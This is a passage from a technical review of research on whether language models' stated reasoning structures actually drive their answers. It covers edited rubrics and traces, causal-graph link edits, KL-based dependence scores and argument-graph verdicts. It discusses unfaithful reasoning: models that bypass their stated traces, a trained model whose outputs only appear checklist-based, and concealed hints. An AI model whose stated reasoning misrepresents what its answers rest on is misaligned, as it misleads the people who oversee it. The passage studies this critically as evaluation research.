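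The execution traces provide the strongest evidence of a bypass. Qwen3-235B wrote traces that agreed with its answers 74% of the time and had an accuracy of 0.71, so it could clearly do the task and use the required format. Yet its F_OOD was 0.16, while Falcon-3 7B, a weaker model with an accuracy of 0.38, reached 0.34. Somov and colleagues call this inverse scaling and attribute it to capable models computing the result directly from the code. This is plausible because the code fully determines the result and a better model needs the trace less.

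However, a model that ignores the edited trace is not necessarily behaving badly. If the code adds 1 to 3 and the trace gives the result as 7, the trace is wrong. The prompt asks the model to simulate Python, so the correct output is 8. Because the test measures whether the answer depends on the trace, a model that gives the correct output can fail it.

### Damaging edits and corrections

Somov and colleagues report that damaging edits generally led a model away from a right answer more easily than corrections led it to one. This is surprising at first, because a damaged structure conflicts with the input while a corrected one agrees with it. If models combine the structure with the input, corrections should be more effective.

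Corrections and damaging edits apply to different items, though. A model receives a correction only where its own structure was wrong, so corrections will tend to fall on questions that are hard for it. The model that misread the student's answer still has that answer in view and may misread it again. Corrections can also be larger. In the chemistry example, the correction changed two entries and the damaging edit changed one. To separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the item, an experimenter would have to apply both kinds of edit to comparable items, for example by giving the model a wrong structure from elsewhere on questions it had answered correctly.

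The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models were an exception to the general pattern, as they were the least likely of the models tested on execution traces to follow a damaging edit. So the asymmetry seems to depend on how easily the model can reach the original answer by another route.

### Giving the last step to a tool

The simplest remedy is to have a tool compute the final answer instead of the model. In a further experiment by Somov and colleagues, the model passes its structure to a tool, which applies C. For a rubric, the model writes a list of true and false values, and the tool counts the true ones. For a table query or an execution trace, the model passes the text of the query or trace. After an edit, the prefill ends with "Final tool call", and the score depends on whether the model passes the edited version to the tool.

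The gap fell below 0.03 for most combinations of model and task. On rubrics it was at most 0.02 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but remained at 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original failure was computational, meaning that the models had trouble applying C themselves. For execution traces, they instead conclude from the improvement that capable models had been bypassing the trace, a shortcut that the tool blocks.

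The drop in the gap doesn't favor either explanation, because the tool both spares the model from computing the answer and prevents it from answering from the input. Removing the input while keeping the computation would separate the explanations better. If a model sees an edited rubric without the student's work and gives the right grade, counting was not the problem.

The result is also weak evidence about whether the model relies on the structure in its own reasoning. The edited list or query is immediately above the place where the model has to write it again, so the model can pass by copying. Passing is not entirely trivial, because a model could restore the original entries to protect its old verdict, and most of the models evidently did not. But once the model has copied the structure, a program computes the answer from it, which is why the answer depends on the structure. In the truck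 example, this would be like the model sending the stated weight and limit to a calculator. The result would reflect the edited weight even if the model would have ignored the edit when answering for itself.

For someone who wants to control a system by editing its checklist, that may be all that matters. But average accuracy with the tool was lower on fact-checking (0.50, against 0.59 without it), execution traces (0.30 against 0.40) and table queries (0.28 against 0.49), and about the same on rubrics (0.29 against 0.28). On table queries, Falcon-3 3B fell from 0.41 to 0.07, which suggests that most of its calls did not run. Such failures can also make the gap look smaller, because the gap can never be larger than F_ID, so the ratio would be more informative here too.

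Some of the reported improvement is also uncertain, because the paper's figures disagree. In its discussion of tools, the paper reports fact-checking gaps without the tool as high as 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, but its score tables imply gaps of 0.41 (0.72 − 0.31) and 0.17 (0.77 − 0.60). Neither model's gap comes near the higher figures with the longer prompts either. On rubrics, the paper reports that Falcon-3 3B still has a gap of 0.18 with the tool, but the tables imply the same gap without it, which would mean the tool made no difference.

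This is probably because parts of the text date from an earlier version. The first version covered eight models and three benchmarks, and the discussion of tools still refers to eight models. Tools probably reduce the gap considerably on fact-checking, since the remaining gaps are at most 0.03, but the reduction for Qwen-3 1.7B may be from 0.17 rather than 0.62.

### Stronger instructions

When an edited checklist contradicts the input, the standard prompt does not specify which one the model should follow. Somov and colleagues therefore tried two longer prompts. In the first, they warned the model that someone might have altered the structure and told it to prioritize the structure over the input. In the second, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

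They conclude that stronger instructions help only a little and inconsistently. This fairly describes the two 8-billion-parameter models they discuss in most detail. With the strongest prompt, Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on rubrics but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. Llama-3.1 8B's score instead fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on rubrics and rose from 0.26 to 0.35 on fact-checking.

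Some larger models responded much more on fact-checking. F_Strong rose from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen-3 14B, from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. For the 32B model, the ratio of F_Strong to F_ID rose from 0.59 to 0.90. This model could evidently follow an edited checklist but had lacked a reason to base its answer on the checklist rather than on its own assessment of the claim. Its accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.58, perhaps because it now also followed its own checklists when they were wrong.

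This is hard to see in the average over all 12 models, where F_Strong on fact-checking rose only from 0.46 to 0.51, partly because Qwen3-235B's outputs became almost entirely unusable. The paper's description of individual models is also unreliable here. According to the text, Falcon-3 7B improved from 0.46 to 0.62 on fact-checking, but the table shows a fall from 0.76 to 0.70.

Instructions did not have this effect with the execution traces. Qwen3-235B's F_OOD was 0.16 with the standard prompt and 0.15 with the strongest, which told it to believe the trace. The model seems to have computed the result from the code instead of following the instruction. It may also have interpreted the instruction as being about conflicts of evidence, and not counted running code as evidence.

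### Training models to follow edits

Somov and colleagues also used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the two 8-billion-parameter models to follow edited structures. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In each pair, the preferred response agrees with the edited structure and the rejected response keeps the original answer.

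Training raised Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong on rubrics from 0.52 to 0.73, but F_ID also rose, from 0.63 to 0.86, so the ratio of F_Strong to F_ID only went from 0.83 to 0.85. Most of the gain in F_Strong therefore seems to come from the model following its own rubrics more often. On execution traces, the ratio rose from 0.55 to 0.62. Llama-3.1 8B had a larger rise on traces, with F_Strong going from 0.22 to 0.34, but the standard deviation across three training runs was 0.14, so the improvement may not be reliable.

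In fact-checking, which gave the most revealing result, training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and its F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93, while F_Strong went from 0.31 to 0.29. The trained model's verdicts were nearly always right and nearly always agreed with its checklists, but fewer than a third of the verdicts that agreed with the model's own checklist also followed the edited one. Someone who read only the model's output would still have every reason to think that it based its verdicts on the checklists.

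*LIFT* (2025) describes a related training method for free-form reasoning. It replaces a reasoning step with a counterfactual statement, taken from a collection of arithmetic equations and facts from Wikidata, and fine-tunes the model to make its steps matter more. It scores the step r_i by how much the replacement lowers the probability of the original answer a to the question q:

Faithfulness(r_i) = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r^(i)),

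where r is the original reasoning and r^(i) is the reasoning with step i replaced. This score needs no target answer, so it can be used on tasks without a fixed rule. But it rewards any loss of confidence in the old answer. In the truck example, a model that became confused after reading that the truck weighed 24 t would score as well as one that correctly concluded that the truck may not cross. The preference pairs used by Somov and colleagues are stricter, because they specify which new answer the model should give.

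### Does the input act only through the structure?

Somov and colleagues relate their experiments to the front-door criterion, which would require the input to affect the answer only through the structure. This is doubtful in all four tasks, because the student's work, the evidence about the claim, the table and the code all remain in the prompt when the model gives its final answer, and nothing prevents the model from using them directly. The scores do not rely on this condition and are better understood as evidence about whether it holds, which it almost certainly doesn't for Qwen3-235B on execution traces.

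An experimenter could test whether the input influences the model's answer directly by changing the input and keeping the structure fixed, as in the experiment with patient records described earlier. For example, suppose the experimenter kept a rubric with six true entries but replaced a good student answer with a poor one. A drop in the grade from 6 to 4 would show that the student's answer had influenced the grade directly. Somov and colleagues change the structure and keep the input fixed, which tests only the path from the structure to the model's answer.

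*Correlation or Causation* (2025) changes the instruction and the chain of thought separately and checks whether the answer changes. For models that think at length before writing a visible chain of thought, it treats the thinking as a third possible cause of the answer. It uses McNemar's test to decide whether an effect could be due to chance. The test compares how many items changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right.

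The same paper also uses a relative effect to adjust for differences between models' starting scores. If an intervention takes one model from 0.9 to 0 and another from 0.7 to 0, the raw effect is larger for the first, even though both have lost all their performance. Dividing F_Strong by F_ID serves much the same purpose, since the score of a model that rarely follows its own structure can't fall as far when someone edits that structure.

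### Deeper structures and newer models

The structures in these experiments are shallow. Every entry in a rubric or fact-checking checklist bears directly on the answer, so there are no intermediate conclusions to update. A table query can contain nested operations, and a trace has many steps, but neither is a graph of statements that support one another. In the truck graph, changing the weight should first change the conclusion that the truck is under the limit, which should then change the answer. A model that counts rubric entries correctly might still fail to carry a change through two or three levels of conclusions.

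Other recent studies cover parts of this problem. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes an audit for language-model agents that replaces one step in the agent's reasoning with a statement that contradicts it, then reruns the agent from that point so that every later step can change. This tests the step's total effect, but in a sequence of thoughts rather than a graph with stated links. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses chains of two to six lookups, but changes the model's internal activations rather than the text.

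*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) comes closer to editing a graph. A Claude model reads a finished chain of thought, extracts a graph from it and marks where each failed line of reasoning begins. It also quotes the first 20 words of every step, so a program can match the nodes to the original text even when a quotation is slightly wrong. The researchers can then delete an entire failed branch from the text. The same matching would help others test an extracted graph by editing the original text. But a second model produces the graph, and deleting a failed branch often doesn't determine what the answer should be.

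*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) edits a grading criterion that the experimenters supply, so it does not test a structure of the model's own. It reverses the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 medical conversations and checks whether the judging model reverses its verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. Both figures are far below most of the rubric scores reported by Somov and colleagues, but the tasks are quite different. The judge has to apply the new criterion to a medical response, whereas the chemistry grader only has to count entries that are already marked. The reversed criteria also came from Mistral-7B, a small model, and the researchers checked them by hand only qualitatively. Even a well-written reversal may not require the opposite verdict, because a response can fail both "clearly recommends seeing a doctor" and "clearly advises against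 seeing a doctor".

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have edited the intermediate conclusions of entailment trees that models wrote themselves and scored the results against a definite target, and none appears to have run such a test on current frontier models. Somov and colleagues tested 12 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, without the extended reasoning that some of them can do. After an edit, a model had to answer immediately, with no room to notice a contradiction or work through its consequences. A model that could reason first might follow the edited structure more carefully, or it might find the error and return to its original answer. The execution traces give some reason to expect the second outcome when the input is enough to solve the problem.

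## Do the stated links match what the model relies on?

The experiments on rubrics and execution traces changed statements, so they show little about whether a model uses the links between statements. *NoisyCausal* tests links directly. Each of its 10,617 questions comes from a causal graph of three to seven variables, such as infection, medicine and recovery. The prompt contains a short story with the probabilities, the observed values and a description of the graph. *NoisyCausal* changes a link in that description and leaves the story unchanged. It supplied the correct graph, so the results concern links that a model receives, not links that it wrote.

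### Deleting, adding and reversing links

With the correct graph, accuracy on 1,000 questions was 85.0%. It fell to 81.7% after the experimenters deleted one link, to 76.8% after they added a false one and to 73.2% after they reversed one. Reversal also lowered accuracy the most when they changed up to four links.

Deletion was probably the mildest edit because the story still contains the deleted relation, whereas a reversed link contradicts the story. The links clearly had some influence. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 80.7% with the full method, 65.3% without a graph and 60.9% with a randomly rewired one. If the model had ignored the links, rewiring them would have barely changed its accuracy.

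Adding misleading sentences such as "Many people believe that taking medicine increases the chance of infection" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, much less than reversing a link did. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a reader can accept that people hold a belief without sharing it.

All these figures measure whether the model still gives its original answer, not whether it gives the answer that the edited graph implies. When a link is reversed, the original answer can easily be the one that the edited graph implies. Suppose 10% of people are infected, and 70% of the infected and 30% of everyone else take a medicine. In the correct graph, infection affects who takes the medicine. If an experimenter reverses that link, the share of infected people is still 10%, because the reversed graph can describe the same population equally well. The answer changes only if the question is about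 an intervention. If everyone had to take the medicine, the infection rate would be 10% according to the correct graph but 21% according to the reversed one, the same as the current rate among people who take it.

Reversing the links is therefore a placebo edit for one question and a relevant edit for the other. *NoisyCausal* contains both kinds of question, so the 11.8-point fall could come from a model following the reversed links where it should, from the reversal causing errors where it shouldn't matter, or both.

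The paper's example of a reversal failure uses this story. The question asks for the infection rate, and the paper marks 10% as wrong and 2.5% as correct. But 2.5% is the share of people still infected after three days, which the benchmark asks for in another question about the same story. The correct answer to the printed question is 10%, so reversing the link did not make the answer wrong.

An example of deletion is more informative. A quarter of students receive tutoring. The pass rate is 80% with tutoring and 50% without, except that the 40% of students with strong ability always pass. The correct graph gives an overall pass rate of 74.5%. Deleting the link from ability to passing should lower it to 57.5%. The printed reasoning arrives at 72.5%, which matches neither graph, because it still lets strong students always pass without tutoring but gives those with tutoring only an 80% chance.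 A score based on accuracy counts this answer as an effect of the deleted link, while a target rate would count it as a failure to follow the edit.

An experimenter could calculate such targets for many of the questions, because the benchmark stores the probabilities behind each question. Testing a model's own links would also be feasible, because GPT-4's links matched the correct ones with an F1 score of 0.85 when it built graphs from undistorted stories.

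### Comparing links in the text with measured dependence

Researchers can also check the links without editing them, by measuring which earlier sentences a model uses as it writes a later one and seeing whether the text presents those sentences as support. Models seldom state these links explicitly in ordinary reasoning traces, so an annotator has to infer them from the wording. The check then compares the model's behaviour with the annotator's interpretation of the text.

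*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides such annotations for 1,260 traces, which contain about 248,000 steps. The traces come from five models answering competition mathematics problems, advanced science questions and debate topics. Three of the models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B, are reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer. The annotation scheme has 14 types of link, including links from a premise to what follows from it, from a plan to the step that carries it out, and from a result to a later expression of doubt. Four researchers annotated 31 traces by hand and agreed closely. Language models then annotated the full collection.

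As their behavioural measure, Lee and colleagues used the attention-blocking scores that Bogdan and colleagues introduced in *Thought Anchors*. If the annotated links reflect what the model uses, the scores should be high where there are links.

The scores predicted the links better than chance, but no better than a rule that ignores the model and links each step to the steps just before it. This rule can do well because writers tend to put premises next to conclusions. Suppose the truck graph appears in the order P1, P2, C1, P3, P4, C2, answer. Choosing the two statements just before each conclusion finds both premises of C1 and both premises of C2. For the answer, the rule correctly chooses C2 but wrongly chooses P4 instead of C1, so it gets five of the six links right.

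Only the long link, from C1 to the answer, distinguishes a good measure from this rule. A more sensitive comparison would be between linked and unlinked pairs of statements the same distance apart. If the linked pairs scored higher, attention blocking would provide information about links that is not visible in the overall comparison.

One annotation rule also creates mismatches between the annotated links and the sentences the model relies on. If a trace repeats an earlier statement, the annotator must link a conclusion to the original, not the repetition. Suppose a model writes "the truck weighs 18 t" at the start, repeats the weight forty sentences later and then concludes that the truck is under the limit. The annotated link goes back to the first sentence, but the model may well take the weight from the repetition. Blocking attention to the first sentence would then change little, even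 though the conclusion depends on the truck's weight in both the annotation and the model's computation.

The automatic annotation also has many errors. The best annotating model reached an F1 score of 0.646 against links drawn by people, and a weaker model had to annotate 289 of the traces after repeated technical failures. Even an ideal measure of dependence would therefore appear to make many mistakes when compared with these annotations. Lee and colleagues could run the attention test only on the two models with 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

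### Errors with no path to the answer

A simpler analysis uses the same annotations to check whether a mistake partway through the reasoning could have affected the model's answer. Lee and colleagues had a language model judge the reasoning steps in the mathematics and science traces, then followed the links from each faulty step to see whether any path led to an answer.

For the three reasoning models, 79.6% of faulty steps had no path to an answer, 14.4% had a path to a wrong answer and 6.0% had a path to a correct one. These are averages over six combinations of model and task, so the 61 faulty steps by GPT-oss in mathematics count as much as the 3,398 by QwQ in science. If all 8,134 faulty steps count equally, the shares are 82.8%, 11.2% and 6.0%.

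The science questions show how much reasoning models differ from the two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3:

| Model | Faulty steps | No path to an answer | Path to a wrong answer | Path to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 3,398 | 82.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,928 | 86.4% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1,409 | 75.2% | 17.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 438 | 39.0% | 37.7% | 23.3% |
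| DeepSeek-V3 | 405 | 28.9% | 59.5% | 11.6% |

Reasoning models often try an approach, notice a problem and start again, which leaves many errors in abandoned attempts. A check of 30 errors with no path to an answer supports this explanation. In 40% of them the model had switched to another strategy, in 33% it had explicitly corrected itself and in 10% it had rejected an assumption. Only 10% were due to a link the annotator had missed. The pattern isn't universal, since 90% of DeepSeek-V3's errors in mathematics also had no path to an answer.

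The large share of unconnected errors seems reliable. When Lee and colleagues used a different model to annotate DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, that share changed only from 89.3% to 89.7%. The split among the remaining errors changed much more. The share of all errors that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share that led to a correct one rose from 3.7% to 9.2%.

The judge's mistakes could explain the strongest apparent evidence of unfaithfulness, which is that models sometimes reach correct answers despite errors in their reasoning. A manual check of 153 steps that the judge had marked as faulty found that 20% weren't errors. If the judge wrongly rejects a sound step on the way to a correct answer, that step counts as an error that the model ignored, so false alarms could account for the entire 6.0%. The science questions are also multiple-choice, so a model can make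 a real mistake and its result can still be closest to the right option.

More fundamentally, these figures come from counting paths in an annotated graph, not from changing faulty steps and observing what happens. A step with no path to the answer can still be one of its causes, even though it isn't a premise. If a model miscalculates, rejects the result as absurd and switches to a better method, the miscalculation helped to produce the answer. Correcting it and letting the model continue might well lead to a different solution.

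### Showing the model only its stated premises

Liu and colleagues, in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure dependence by hiding text from the model. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question in a series of numbered steps, each with a subgoal, some reasoning and a result.
2. A second model reads the response and lists the premises of each step and of the answer. This produces the semantic graph, which represents what follows from what according to the meaning of the text.
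3. The original model processes each step again in three contexts. It sees the question with all earlier steps, then the question with only the listed premises, and finally the question alone.
4. The researchers compare the model's token probabilities across the three contexts.

They compare probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For distributions P and Q over possible next tokens w, it is

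KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) ln [P(w) / Q(w)].

Let q be the question and s the step or answer under examination. The two components of dependence are then

D1 = Σ KL(p(· | q, all earlier steps) ‖ p(· | q, premises of s))

D2 = Σ KL(p(· | q, premises of s) ‖ p(· | q)),

where each sum runs over the tokens of s, and the model also sees the part of s that comes before the current token. D2 measures what the premises add to the question. D1 measures what the other earlier steps add to the premises. The unfaithful share is D1/(D1 + D2). Liu and colleagues calculate it for the answer alone, and also for a whole response by adding up D1 and D2 over all its steps.

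In the truck graph, the premises of the answer are C1 ("the truck is under the limit") and C2 ("the bridge is open"). The table below gives invented probabilities that the model answers "may cross" in each context, assuming the answer is a single token with two options.

| | Uses C1 and C2 | Goes back to P1 and P2 | Uses C1 and C2, with a hint | Answers from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier steps | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
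| Only C1 and C2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Only the question | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| D1 | 0.017 | 0.333 | 0.017 | 0 |
| D2 | 0.368 | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0 |
| Unfaithful share | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.31 | undefined |

The first model relies on little besides C1 and C2, so its share is low. The second model's answer becomes uncertain when the weight and the limit are hidden, even though C1 already contains the conclusion drawn from them. This model's share is high because it relies on statements that the graph links to the answer only through C1.

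The last column shows a limitation of the score. If the question contains all the facts and the model ignores its own reasoning, the three probabilities are the same and there is no dependence to divide among the steps. The score describes how a model's reliance on its earlier steps is distributed, so it doesn't detect a model that bypasses them. Bypassing them was the most likely explanation for Qwen3-235B's results on execution traces.

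Liu and colleagues also give a real example, in which Qwen3-30B finds the area enclosed by a circle. It rearranges the equation, completes the square, finds the radius and calculates the area, with each step resting only on the one before. For the third step, D1 is 3.77 and D2 is 25.0, so the unfaithful share is 3.77/28.77, or 0.13. For the whole response it is 0.05. The second step's share is necessarily zero because its one premise is the only earlier step. A graph that linked every step to all earlier steps would also always have a share of zero, so the result is meaningful only if the graph leaves out unneeded links.

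### Testing the score with hidden hints

To check whether the score responds to unfaithful reasoning, Liu and colleagues told the model that an expert considered its original answer correct, and instructed it not to mention this. Qwen3-30B's unfaithful share for the answer rose from 3.14% to 5.01% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, from 2.93% to 6.21% on a harder set of mathematics problems, and from 5.45% to 7.73% on questions that combine facts from several documents. The share for the whole response didn't rise, which is consistent with the hint mainly affecting the final answer.

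They also gave the model an outline of its earlier solution, again telling it not to mention the outline. The outline should affect every step, and the share for the whole response did rise, from 25.97% to 32.84% on the document questions. The rise on MATH was much smaller, from 17.65% to 18.92%, and almost disappeared when a different model extracted the graphs (19.67% to 19.84%). The effect of the expert's endorsement on the answer was about the same with either extractor.

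The score evidently responds to hints, but perhaps not for the intended reason. D1 measures reliance on earlier steps that aren't premises, and a hint is part of the prompt rather than an earlier step. If the hint stays in the prompt when the researchers calculate the score, as their definitions suggest, the model can predict the answer fairly well before it is given any premises. D2 then falls and the unfaithful share rises, even if D1 stays the same. This happens in the third column of the table, where the hint alone raises the share from 0.04 to 0.31. Greater reliance on unlisted steps would also raise the share, so reports of such tests should give D1 and D2 separately.

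The score also depends on the response format. When Liu and colleagues let the model write MATH solutions in its own format, the answer's share was 9.18% without the hint and 18.47% with it, about three times as high as before. The 3% from the first experiment is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much of an answer's dependence typically lies outside its stated premises.

Answers with a high unfaithful share also tended to be those the model was less sure of, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and tasks, but they weren't consistently more likely to be wrong. When a model is almost certain of its answer in every context, hidden steps can't change its probabilities much. The score may therefore partly reflect how hard the question was rather than which steps the model used.

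Training did not reduce the share. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions to MATH problems, the share for whole responses rose from 17.26% to 19.77%. Adding an objective that rewards steps the model can predict from their premises brought it to 19.66%, a difference well within the margin of error. Also removing unnecessary steps from the training solutions lowered it to 18.25%, still above the starting point.

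### Removing steps that lead nowhere

If a graph's links are accurate, removing a step with no path to the answer should make no difference. Liu and colleagues also tested this, by deleting all such steps and having the models generate their answers again. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and task. The two exceptions were both on document questions, where Qwen3-4B lost 3.34 points and Ministral-3-8B lost 1.34.

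This is a placebo edit, and the models mostly passed. It fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that many errors have no path to an answer, and it goes further by changing the text. However, accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions, so the share of changed answers would have been a stricter measure. As with any placebo edit, the result would be much stronger if a relevant edit to the same responses, removing steps that do have a path to the answer, lowered accuracy.

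The exceptions are worth examining for the same reason. On document questions, a small model might rely on a step that only copies a fact from the documents, because the copy keeps that fact close by when the model answers. The step may look unnecessary because the original text is still available. In that case, the graph would correctly show what the answer logically needs but not what the model uses.

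### Interpreting a mismatch

When measured dependence and stated links disagree, the annotation may be wrong. Liu and colleagues report that three models extracted very similar graphs from the same MATH solutions, with pairwise F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.95. This suggests that the annotations are consistent, but it is weaker evidence that they are accurate, since similar models can make similar mistakes. Annotating these solutions is also easier than annotating long, unstructured traces, where Lee and colleagues found much lower agreement between models and people. Checking every link by hand would take a lot of work, but researchers could check a sample of those on which the text and the measure disagree.

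The annotator also has to decide what counts as a premise. Under Liu and colleagues' formal definition, a step that follows from the question alone has no premises, but they instruct the extracting model to include any earlier result that the step uses. A link can therefore be correct under one standard and incorrect under the other.

Alternatively, the measure of dependence may be poor. Bogdan and colleagues found that attention blocking and regeneration gave quite different results, so a mismatch with one might disappear with the other. Both attention blocking and the method of Liu and colleagues count every change in token probabilities, including those that only reflect wording. If a model calls the truck "the lorry" in one step and repeats the word later, hiding the first step will make the later one less predictable, even though the argument is the same.

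Hiding steps can also change the model's predictions simply because the solution now has gaps. In principle, p(· | q, premises of s) should be an average over everything the other steps might have contained. Liu and colleagues approximate it by deleting those steps, so their measure counts any effect of the gaps themselves as dependence on the missing text. Substituting a different premise, as researchers can do in logic puzzles, avoids the gap but may create a contradiction.

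A task with a known dependence can help separate these explanations. Suppose the truck's weight appears only in P1, and an experimenter chooses it at random. If the model later states correctly how far the truck is under the limit (2 t, for example), and does so for many different weights, it must have used P1 or a repetition of it. An annotation that leaves out the link is then wrong, and so is a measurement that shows no dependence.

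If both pass this test and still disagree about another link, the most plausible explanation is a real gap between the text and the computation. The experimenter can confirm the gap with an edit. If the measure indicates that the answer depends directly on P1, but the text links P1 to the answer only through C1, then changing the weight in P1 while leaving C1 alone should change the answer.

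## What changes when a program computes the answer from the graph?

When a model writes its own answer, the links it states may not be the ones it relies on. Some designers avoid this by having a program do the last step, as Somov and colleagues did when they had a tool total the rubric. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, do the same with whole argument graphs. In their systems, called ArgLLMs, a model writes and scores arguments for and against a claim, and a fixed formula computes a verdict from the scores. The verdict must then depend on the graph, but it is less clear how much a reader can learn about the model from the graph.

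### From arguments to a verdict

An ArgLLM first prompts the model for one short argument that supports the claim and one that attacks it. A deeper version also prompts for one argument supporting and one attacking each of those two, which makes seven statements including the claim. In response to separate prompts, the model then rates how compelling each argument is, from 0% to 100%.

The result is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), the same kind of graph as in *ArgLLM-App*. It has attack links, support links and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's strength before other arguments are considered. A rule called a gradual semantics then calculates each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters.

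Freedman and colleagues mainly use a rule called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It starts from the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose strength is simply their base score, and works towards the claim. For each argument, it combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of the attackers into one number, and does the same for the supporters:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ),

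with F = 0 if there are none. If v₀ is the base score, a the combined attack and s the combined support, the final strength is

σ = v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a) if s ≥ a

σ = v₀ − v₀(a − s) if a > s.

The score therefore moves towards 1 if the supporting arguments are stronger and towards 0 if the attacking arguments are, and a larger gap between the two sides moves it further. An ArgLLM accepts the claim if its final strength is above 0.5.

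Suppose the claim is that a patient should take ibuprofen for a sprained ankle. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5. One argument supports it ("ibuprofen reduces swelling", 0.7) and one attacks it ("ibuprofen can irritate the stomach", 0.6). The support leads by 0.1, so the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Deleting arguments gives these results:

| Graph | Calculation | Strength | Verdict |
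|---|---|---|---|
| Both arguments | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.55 | Accept |
| Without the attacker | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.85 | Accept |
| Without the supporter | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.20 | Reject |
| Neither argument | 0.5 | 0.50 | Reject |

The target rate is 100% for any edit to the scores or links, because the program that computes the verdict also defines the target. The flip rate can be much lower. For example, deleting the attacker changes the claim's strength by 0.30 but doesn't change the verdict.

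The formula doesn't use the wording of the arguments. If someone changes "ibuprofen reduces swelling" to "ibuprofen increases swelling" but leaves the score at 0.7, the verdict stays the same. For the verdict to reflect the new wording, the system would have to get a new score from the model, and the formula guarantees nothing about that score.

### What the contestability guarantee covers

Freedman and colleagues also prove that users can contest a verdict by editing the graph. They call an argument "pro" if its path to the claim contains an even number of attack links, and "con" if it contains an odd number, so an argument that attacks an attacker of the claim is pro. Under DF-QuAD, adding a pro argument or raising its base score never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument or raising its base score never increases it. In one of their examples, the system rejected a true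 claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who noticed a fallacy in that argument could lower its score to 0.5, and the system would then accept the claim.

The proof requires the graph to be a tree, with exactly one path from each argument to the claim and no cycles. Without this condition, an argument can be pro along one path and con along another. Suppose argument A supports a claim with a base score of 0.5, and also attacks B, another supporter with a base score of 0.9. Raising A's score from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the claim's strength from 0.91 to 0.86, because weakening B lowers the claim's strength more than A's added support raises it.

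Such graphs occur in practice, for example in ArgRAG, a fact-checking system (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025). It treats retrieved passages as arguments, and a model labels which ones support or contradict the claim or each other. Every link between two passages runs in both directions, so the guarantee for trees doesn't cover these graphs. Users can still contest the result. In one example, a user judges the quality of the studies behind two passages, lowers the supporting passage's score to 0.1 and raises the opposing one's to 0.9. The claim's score then drops to 0.46, just below the threshold.

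Even in a tree, "never lowers" allows the claim's strength to stay the same. If the ibuprofen claim had another supporter with a score of 1, the combined support would be 1 whatever score "reduces swelling" had. Freedman and colleagues write in their introduction that an edit "will have a measurable effect on the output", but their result for DF-QuAD is weaker than that. They state a stricter version for a different rule, the quadratic energy model, under which the claim's strength must change unless it is already 1. This version also needs an exception for arguments with a base score of 0, which stay at 0 under that rule however strong their attackers are. It holds when base scores are strictly between 0 and 1.

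A change in strength may also leave the verdict the same. In the ibuprofen example, the system would reject the claim only if the attacker's score rose from 0.6 to 0.7.

### Why the effects of separate deletions do not add up

Because the formula is fixed, a program can calculate the effect of any deletion exactly. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *ARGORA*, a system in which several model instances act as experts and debate a question. Each expert's main answer becomes the root of its own tree, and another instance, the orchestrator, assigns the base scores. ARGORA deletes the link from an argument x to its parent, recalculates everything above it, and scores the argument by

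Δ(x) = σ(m) − σ₋ₓ(m),

where σ(m) is the strength of the main answer m in the full graph and σ₋ₓ(m) is its strength after the deletion. A positive score means that x supported the answer on balance. This is a total effect, since the program updates all the intermediate arguments.

In the ibuprofen graph, the supporter scores 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35 and the attacker 0.55 − 0.85 = −0.30. These add up to 0.05, which is exactly how far the two arguments together moved the claim from 0.5. It is tempting to conclude that the scores divide the result among the arguments, but small changes to the graph show otherwise:

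| Graph | Strength | Δ of each supporter | Δ of the attacker | Sum of all Δ | Actual shift from the base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second supporter of 0.7 | 0.655 | 0.105 | −0.30 | −0.09 | 0.155 |
| Original, but the claim starts at 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

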